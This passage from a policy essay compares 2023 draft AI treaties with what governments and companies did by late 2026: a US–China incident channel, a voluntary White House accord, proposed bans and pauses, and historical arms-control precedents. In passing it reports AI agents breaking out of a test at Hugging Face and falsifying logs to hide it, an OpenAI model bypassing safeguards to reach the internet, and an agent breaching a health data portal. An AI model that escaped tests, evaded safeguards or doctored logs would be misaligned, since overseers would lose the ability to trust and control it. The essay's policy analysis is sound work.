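The early-warning convention of 1986 is a better model because it defines a reportable accident and makes reporting a duty. Under the US–China channel as announced, Washington could treat a break-in like the one in July as a private matter between two American companies and tell Beijing nothing. The two governments could close part of this gap by following the convention and requiring a report whenever an AI incident might affect the other country. They could agree on this requirement without settling their disputes about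 chips or capability.

A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although a telephone link had connected the two ministries since 2008.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published that commitment. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more decisions but is weaker evidence of a commitment, since only the US has described it and there is no agreed text.

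On 29 September Trump ordered the US government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The MIRI draft uses "superintelligence" only for AI that could destroy humanity, but official American usage now applies the word to any AI, even simple systems such as spam filters. Negotiators who wanted to use the drafts would have to redefine the term or choose another one.

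On 15 November the US State Department announced that the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and India, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology. The group includes some of the countries that Belfield wanted in his Secure Chips Agreement, though not Taiwan or the Netherlands. The State Department's account contains nothing like his main condition, that members sell advanced chips only to countries that meet safety standards. China's foreign ministry objected to "closed, exclusive groupings".

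### The White House accord and the Sanders bill

On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and adds no legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

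Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

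The first layer includes a promise to stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways, which closely matches the July break-in at Hugging Face. This is the clearest sign in any of the official responses that the break-in affected the wording.

The outside evaluator is also the closest any government came in 2026 to the independent checks in the drafts. But the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will work out the standards among themselves. Two companies could hire evaluators of very different strictness and both comply. Miotti's 2023 objection to company safety policies also applies to the accord, since no company has to produce evidence of safety before it starts training.

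In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill on 23 September that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Two months later Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, was still calling on Congress to ban superintelligence and saying that it could not wait until 2027. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

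### Limits that companies set for themselves

Companies went further than governments on slowing development. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training its next model, from November to January. He said Anthropic needed the time to protect its models better against theft and make their behaviour more reliable. According to Business Standard, he stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay.

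Amodei also proposed five principles for a US law, which Mynavi News summarised in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks before training a new leading model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and the authorities could block dangerous ones. Independent evaluators would get almost the same access as employees, much as banking supervisors work inside banks. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop its successor. The authorities could also stop the training or release of a model that reached a certain ability without matching safeguards.

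UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei described two options for the last principle, a limit on the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable and a rule based on what a model can do, and preferred the second. He considered a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable.

The waiting period is the newest of these ideas. It aims at recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one with less and less human involvement. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself, with an exception for work on safety and security. If every new model must wait *w* days before helping with the next, a company can go through at most 365/*w* such rounds a year:

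| Waiting period | Maximum number of rounds a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 4 |

Developers now release perhaps a few major models a year, so the 14-day rule will hardly slow them. The 90-day rule could already slow them, and both would slow them much more if AI shortened the time to build a model from months to weeks. Unlike a compute cap, these rules do not weaken as training methods improve. But somebody has to decide which models are new enough to count, and researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

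Outsiders also cannot check the delay or the waiting period. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in a document for investors in October. A waiting period could be enforced only if evaluators inside the company could see which models its researchers were using. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects instead that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to set an example on safety, and so encourages others to race.

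On the same day, OpenAI published its proposal for limits based partly on perplexity and called for common safety standards for all developers. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Altman and Brockman complained that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Governments have the same difficulty with a compute cap, because each has to trust that the others are keeping to it.

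### The 2023 clauses and the 2026 outcomes

| Clause in the 2023 drafts | Nearest outcome by early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above a compute cap (Miotti and others) | None between governments; Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence in the United States | None unless the bill passes |
| Yearly limit on the growth of capability (OpenAI) | Anthropic's 14-day wait and Amodei's proposal for 60 to 90 days | Company experiment and a suggestion for a law |
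| International agency with powers of inspection (OpenAI, Miotti) | The leaders' call to explore an institution | None |
| Direct line from a government to AI companies (Miotti) | US–China channel for AI incidents | Political promise, not operating in mid-November |
| Emergency plans, with a register of large projects and shutdown drills (Miotti) | OpenAI's decision to pause its own training | Company decision |
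| Independent evaluation (OpenAI, Miotti) | Outside evaluators under the White House accord | Voluntary |
| Scientific commission (Ho and colleagues) | First brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI | Advisory, from a body the UN created in 2025 |

OpenAI suggested in 2023 that leading developers could agree, with the backing of a new international organisation, to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. Amodei's waiting period has a similar purpose, but it would slow one cause of that growth rather than limit the growth directly, and it would apply only in the United States.

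The emergency plan is the clause that governments have matched least. Neither the leaders' call nor the US–China fact sheet has a plan for stopping a training run. In September OpenAI found the problem and stopped its own models. A government that wanted to stop them first would have needed the kind of list and telephone line that Miotti described. A single country could easily fill this gap, because doing so needs no treaty.

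Legislators passed the existing binding rules on AI safety before the July break-in. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A company could therefore ignore the accord without breaking the law, though it might break the law by hiding a serious incident from European or Californian regulators.

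### Whether anyone used the drafts

The early-warning convention of 1986 drew on the earlier guidelines and repeated a distinctive phrase from them. Similar evidence that governments used the AI drafts might be a figure repeated from the drafts, such as 10^24 FLOP, a clause with the same structure, or a reference to the drafts in an official document.

The leaders' call mentions no draft from 2023 or 2025 and no compute threshold, and it proposes no treaty. The phrase "capability thresholds" resembles OpenAI's wording of 2023, but governments had already promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to work on thresholds for severe risk. The lack of citations is fairly weak evidence that the drafts had no influence, however, since heads of government seldom credit a think tank in a one-page statement.

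The US–China channel is the easiest outcome to explain without the drafts. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and Berkowitz reports that some people compared the new channel to that "red telephone". Any diplomat trying to stop an incident from escalating would think of a hotline. Miotti's direct line also had a different purpose, which was to connect a government with the companies it regulates.

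The July break-in also cannot have started the wider dialogue, though it may have made a channel for incidents seem more urgent. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported the dialogue in May, just after Trump visited Beijing, and attributed it to a shared worry about misuse by terrorists and criminals. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos came a month before the dialogue, so that incident could have contributed.

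Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he and Stubb were responding to concerns from representatives of AI companies when they made the leaders' call, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), and he compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. DCNews reported that the sponsors also cited the attack on Hugging Face. None of these accounts mentions a draft treaty.

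There is better evidence that one idea from 2023 survived, the comparison with the IAEA. OpenAI's founders proposed "something like an IAEA" in May 2023. In June, Guterres, who knew that AI executives had suggested such a body, said he was open to it. In September 2026 he endorsed the leaders' call, whose sponsors use the same comparison. That week Altman and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council, with the head of Hugging Face, and asked for international cooperation and common testing standards. The 2023 proposals may well have influenced the 2026 call. But the IAEA is famous, and people had often made the same comparison for other technologies, so governments could have arrived at it themselves.

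Campaigners may also have influenced the Sanders bill. In June Miotti had proposed that the United States ban superintelligence at home before negotiating with other countries, and the bill would impose such a ban. But many people had already called for a ban by then, including the tens of thousands who signed the 2025 statement.

The drafts probably had little direct effect on what governments did in 2026. The accord's audits resemble practices in finance, the channel resembles the Cold War hotline, and the leaders' institution resembles the IAEA. All three would probably have looked much the same if nobody had drafted a treaty in 2023. The exact wording of the drafts remains untested, because no government or international body has opened a negotiation in which a delegation could propose it.

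### Why the cheapest clauses moved first

The ideas that demanded least of the parties who had to agree advanced first. A channel for incidents requires almost nothing of a government until it is used, and governments can explore an institution without committing to join one. Outside evaluation is a somewhat greater burden on companies, but the accord lets each choose its evaluator, and the companies already test their own models. A cap on training would have required the United States and China to give up part of an industry that both regard as essential, and Trump said after the September summit that America would not be "putting on brakes".

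The list of signatories also helps explain why the call did not mention a cap. None of the twenty countries is home to a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, so most of them could have supported a cap without giving up much. But a cap without the United States and China would do almost nothing, and demanding one would have made it harder to persuade them to join. Stubb openly hoped to bring both into talks, so a statement that many countries could sign was useful to him even if its demands were modest.

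The kind of harm also affected what governments took up. In July the agents got out of a test, and the obvious remedies were safer tests, independent checks and a duty to tell others quickly. A compute cap would have addressed the break-in only indirectly, by preventing a company from building such capable agents. If a newly scaled-up model had caused a disaster, ministers would have found the cap easier to justify.

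The smaller steps were also easier to verify. A government can tell without inspectors whether the other side answers a hotline, but a cap requires chip registers and inspections that governments have not set up. Companies could slow down without solving this problem because they need nobody else's agreement, although each must then trust its competitors to do the same or accept the loss.

Governments moved in the same order after Chernobyl, dealing with warnings and assistance first and reactor safety years later. They also moved much faster then. The IAEA's board ordered a negotiation 25 days after the explosion, while the leaders' call for states to explore an institution came ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Guterres's deadline is November 2027, sixteen months after the break-in.

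A modest first step does not rule out a larger one. In August 1963, less than two months after agreeing on the hotline, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been negotiating a test ban since 1958 and could resume those talks once the politics changed. The United States and China have no earlier negotiations on an AI limit to resume.

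## What was missing in 2023 and what a new crisis would still need

A finished draft would shorten talks on limiting AI, but whether talks begin depends on conditions outside the text. Earlier negotiations suggest five: a harm that governments accept was caused by AI, the consent of the United States and China, a government willing to table a draft, a forum with a mandate to negotiate, and someone paid to keep the text current. None of these was fully in place in November 2023, which explains the lack of a treaty better than any flaw in the drafts does.

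| Condition | November 2023 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that governments blame on AI | Predictions only | Break-ins by AI agents, with limited damage |
| Consent of the United States and China | Agreement to talk | Agreement to talk and to set up an incident channel; both reject a slowdown |
| Government ready to table a draft | None | None, though Finland and Norway lead a call for an institution |
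| Forum with a mandate to negotiate | None | None, though the UN has a forum for discussion |
| Someone paid to keep a text current | Nobody | MIRI, for its own draft |

### A harm that governments blame on AI

The case for a treaty in 2023 rested on predictions. The Center for AI Safety's statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which together had already killed millions of people, but no minister at Bletchley could point to a comparable disaster caused by AI.

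The incidents of 2026 gave ministers real cases to cite. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions a case in Australia, where the government said that an OpenAI agent had breached a health data portal. As with Chernobyl, a government was complaining about damage from a technology developed abroad. Australia also signed the leaders' call in September. But neither incident was bad enough to make a government restrict its own industry. In mid-September President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as a "sick conspiracy", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

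Governments also have to agree on the cause of a crisis. Other countries could detect the Chernobyl accident from its fallout, whereas the evidence about an AI incident is mostly in the developer's own records. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR could investigate because OpenAI cooperated, but a government that suspected a foreign company or army could not count on such cooperation. Under aviation rules, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation, and the country that built the aircraft can take part. Nobody has agreed on a similar rule for AI.

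Experts disagree about how bad an incident would have to be. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In a later VOA report, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another think tank, expected AI mistakes to cost lives repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

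The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 39 experts appointed in October 2023, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The group did not recommend an agency at that point, but it thought states might need a stronger institution, with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated.

The incidents of 2026 arguably meet the first half of that test. But the advisers did not say how to measure seriousness or who should decide when the test has been met, so a government that opposes an agency can always claim that it has not. The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and her co-authors at least gives that decision to the AI safety institutes.

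### What Washington and Beijing would accept

Relations between the United States and China were poor in 2023. Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China, and the British hosts left China out of the second day's talks among like-minded states. On 15 November, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed an official dialogue on AI, as Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* records. The dialogue met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026.

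Trump and Xi now meet often. They had met three times in 2026 by November, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* expected a fourth meeting in December at the G20 summit in Miami. Chips remain a source of friction. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

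The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Trump's speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, in which he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He also called the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed very careful management. Consistent with both statements, he has so far accepted controls that American companies run themselves and a way of contacting Beijing, but not rules made or enforced by an international body.

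Beijing says more about the danger but is no more willing to accept a limit. In June Xi warned of a "loss of control" of AI, and in Shenzhen he asked Trump for closer coordination against its safety risks. But his government rejects calls to slow development. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told CBS News that Chinese officials see such calls as an American effort "to assert its technological dominance". Dario Amodei made this reading easier by arguing that democracies should keep as large a lead over autocracies as possible, so that they had room to slow down safely. China's foreign ministry replied that "narratives of threat" only disrupted the global governance of AI.

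The two governments would also disagree about where to set a limit. Beijing has reason to refuse a freeze at the present level because it would preserve the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, has pointed out that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would stop both countries from training anything close to their best models, but it would set the leader back more, which gives Washington a reason to object. Neither government is therefore likely to accept the other's preferred limit unless it fears the technology more than its rival.

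The US and China agree more about keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the new talks were meant to stop such models from spreading to non-state actors, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. A September article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called preventing misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. But Xi has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, so the two governments would soon have to decide whether a clause against the spread of powerful models covered openly published ones.

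American experts disagree about how much to ask for. McGuire wanted the talks to aim for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's. In July, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objected that this would turn a conversation about risk into an arms control negotiation. It also described a milder proposal, a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines, as too much to hope for in the next phase. Two months later the governments agreed on the incident channel, without red lines. McGuire now thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

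### A sponsor and a forum

The British government chaired the 2023 summit and could have circulated a draft text. But a week before the meeting the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Britain, one of the two most likely sponsors of Miotti's treaty, had therefore declined before the summit began.

Finland and Norway have gone further than Britain did, but their call lists aims and contains no treaty articles. To become sponsors like those of 1986 and 1996, they would have to submit a text to a body that can order a negotiation.

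The UN's newest forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is only for discussion. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 so that governments could exchange experience and discuss cooperation on civilian AI, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Guterres's successor will inherit his request for a global framework by November 2027, and may not put much effort into meeting a deadline somebody else set. The United States also opposes central control of AI by international bodies, as Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025.

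Three other routes are open, each with a different weakness:

- The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva exists to negotiate arms treaties and includes the United States and China. It works by consensus, so any of its 65 members can block it, and it has not finished a treaty since 1996.
- The General Assembly can order a negotiation by majority vote. It did so for nuclear weapons in December 2016, and a conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons the following July, after about four weeks of formal sessions. Every nuclear-armed state stayed away.
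- The Security Council can bind all states without a treaty. In April 2004 it unanimously ordered every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups.

The 2004 resolution is the most useful precedent for the aim that Washington and Beijing share. President George W. Bush had called for it in September 2003. The following February the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted passing nuclear technology to other countries, and the council acted within three months. No state had to sign or ratify anything. This route would not work for a compute cap, because the United States and China could each veto limits on their own companies. But they might both vote for a resolution that required every state to secure its most dangerous models against theft.

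### Keeping a draft current

The MIRI draft is the only full treaty text with paid researchers working on it. A foreign ministry would first have to ask the researchers which of their two versions they recommend. Their work depends on donors, who can lose interest between crises. Miotti has not updated the compute cap in his treaty and now campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

Governments do revise technical limits when someone influential wants them to. In the 1990s the United States required licences to export computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia, and ordinary computers kept overtaking the limit. The government raised it from 28,000 million theoretical operations per second to 85,000 million in January 2001, and to 190,000 million a year later.

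Computer companies had asked for those increases because the old limit was costing them sales. A compute cap would instead need to be lowered, and no industry would lobby to tighten its own limit. Someone would have to be paid to propose the reduction on a fixed date.

### Texts with American and Chinese authors

Governments have so far ignored the drafts written by Western campaigners, but they have twice drawn on a long-running unofficial dialogue. Since October 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua's security centre (CISS) have brought together American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. The two teams first had to agree on vocabulary, so they wrote a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024. They also agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed that principle in November 2024, according to a participant at an event recorded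 by Brookings (2025). The dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

In September two members of the dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published new proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report, summarises the terms:

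| Subject | Proposal | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Only humans may start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure | Sisson |
| Nuclear weapons | AI may not decide by itself to use them or attack nuclear command systems | Jiang |
| Civilian infrastructure | Protections for energy, finance and healthcare | Jiang |
| Vocabulary | A shared definition of "meaningful human control" | Jiang |
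| Communication | A military hotline for AI incidents | Jiang |

The two authors worried about accidents. An AI system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country it attacked could have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack. One side's automatic defence might also look like an attack to the other and trigger a response before any human understood what had happened. With a hotline, a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

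Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The terms Reuters reports include no limit on training, no agency and no inspections, so the proposals are narrower than press comparisons with nuclear safeguards suggest. Another country would find it hard to check whether a human approved a cyberattack. One list of proposals is written from an American perspective and the other from a Chinese one, so negotiators would have to merge them into one text. The lists overlap most on nuclear command systems, so that is the obvious place to start.

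Even a hotline depends on how each government makes decisions. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has warned that Chinese officials will not talk to Americans in a crisis until their top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". Jiang's hotline is meant for exchanges too fast for people to follow, so officers on both sides would need permission to answer without waiting for instructions.

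Recent statements suggest that the two governments need the shared definition Jiang requested. In Bessent's account, the Shenzhen understanding requires human involvement in "any military decisions" made by AI but rules out autonomous AI only for "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Only the first rule would cover a drone choosing its route. The governments also use different names for the subject. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements of their September agreement, which the White House called a Super Intelligence Dialogue and China's State Council called an AI Dialogue.

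Another joint paper is closer to the subject of the 2023 drafts. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, examines how the two countries could check each other's AI commitments, drawing on their past cooperation. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers, including José Jaime Villalobos, who co-wrote the 2023 review of proposals for AI institutions. It is a research paper rather than a set of clauses, but a Chinese official could read it without suspecting that Americans had written it to hold China back.

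### Objections to planning around a crisis

MIRI's researchers think governments should not wait for a disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute's public work, argue in their 2025 book that a superintelligence would have good reason to hide its intentions until nobody could stop it. If so, there might be no chance to respond after the first unmistakable harm. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that does not share MIRI's certainty, warned in September that AI models could soon exceed people's ability to understand and control them.

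In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and people caught them. This is partial evidence against the idea that no warning will come, because it shows that weaker systems can cause visible trouble before stronger ones exist. But a warning is useful only if governments have time to act on it. Even if they moved as fast as they did in 1986, the first chip registers would take about ten months. By then, a cap chosen on the day of the disaster would have loosened by a factor of about 2.5 if methods improved threefold a year, or about 4.5 if they improved sixfold.

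Governments can sign a draft before a crisis, and MIRI wrote its text hoping they would. The political danger is that a minister who has promised to act after a clear warning can use that promise as a reason to do nothing now. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, keeping drafts for a crisis is a poor second choice to signing one now, but still better than having no draft.

The second objection is that frightened governments write bad rules. The United States passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officials had asked Congress for some of its surveillance powers in the 1990s without success, so the law is also an example of a prepared text that passed because of a shock. Among the AI proposals, a parliament would most regret hurriedly approving the ban on research in the MIRI draft and the clause allowing military strikes.

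The usual defense of drafting early is that governments will write rules in a panic anyway, and a text that critics have had years to attack is likely to be better than one written in two weeks. This is true only if critics read the drafts, and few have publicly criticized the MIRI articles in detail. Expiry dates are another remedy, but a weak one. Congress put expiry dates on sixteen provisions of the PATRIOT Act, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. An AI treaty with a renewable term would work better if its strictest clauses needed a new vote to continue.

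Negotiators may also distrust a text because of who wrote it. Officials who doubt MIRI's view of superintelligence may suspect that this view shaped every clause of its draft. Beijing may also distrust the draft because it comes from a California organisation at a time when China sees talk of slowing down as an American tactic. Drafts from AI companies raise the opposite suspicion, that they understate the danger.

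Private groups have overcome this distrust by bringing governments in early. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a private Swiss association, prepared the drafts that became the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It took them to government experts in 1947 and to a conference in Stockholm in 1948 before states met to negotiate. In 1997, a group of lawyers, scientists and disarmament campaigners wrote a complete model treaty to abolish nuclear weapons. Costa Rica submitted it to the UN, but the nuclear powers never negotiated on it, and the states that banned nuclear weapons in 2017 wrote a much shorter text of their own. In these cases, who wrote the first draft mattered less than whether the governments that had to obey the rules helped to write them.

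### What can be done before a crisis

Joint drafting takes the longest of the steps that need no new technology. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts began meeting in 2019, and the two presidents endorsed one of their principles five years later. R. David Edelman, who has taken part for seven years, told Brookings (2026) that shared anxiety about AI seems to unite the two countries. The two sides might start by defining a reportable incident, because their governments have already promised to use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then need an agreed threshold for notifying each other and technical staff to run the system. His example of a likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country.

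Trial inspections can begin before there is a treaty. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 stayed unratified for sixteen years, largely because the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In August and September 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear test on its territory. The two governments agreed on new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December.

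Norway has done something similar, though it has no nuclear weapons. From 2007 it worked with Britain on ways to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads. In a 2009 exercise, a Norwegian team played a nuclear-armed state and British experts played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. The two governments could run the same kind of exercise in a data centre, with one team hiding a prohibited training run and the other trying to find it. A university could lend a cluster of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, for a few weeks. This would show how often software for recognising training fails when someone is trying to hide the training.

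Inspectors take longer to find than equipment. Keeping one person on duty at a site at all hours takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works perhaps 35. A hundred large data centres would need around 500 inspectors, roughly the whole staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which costs about €80 million a year. The chemical weapons inspectors had four years to prepare. An AI agency could prepare faster if it recruited from the national AI safety institutes and from the outside evaluators that companies have promised to admit under the White House accord. Governments could help by asking those evaluators to take a common training course and by paying for places on it.

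The numbers in the drafts need a yearly review, which requires no agreement between governments. On the same date each year, a small committee could publish the compute cap needed to give the protection the original cap was meant to provide, along with the evidence for the change and the names of members who disagreed. A government that used the draft after a disaster would then have a current number and could see how uncertain it was.

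Sweden proposed a body of this kind for nuclear testing when a complete test ban was politically out of reach. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created a group of scientific experts to work out how seismic stations around the world could detect secret explosions. The group ran three international trials, starting in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996 and based its monitoring system largely on that work. Finland and Norway could propose a similar group for AI at the next Global Dialogue, and no country would have to stop training models to take part.
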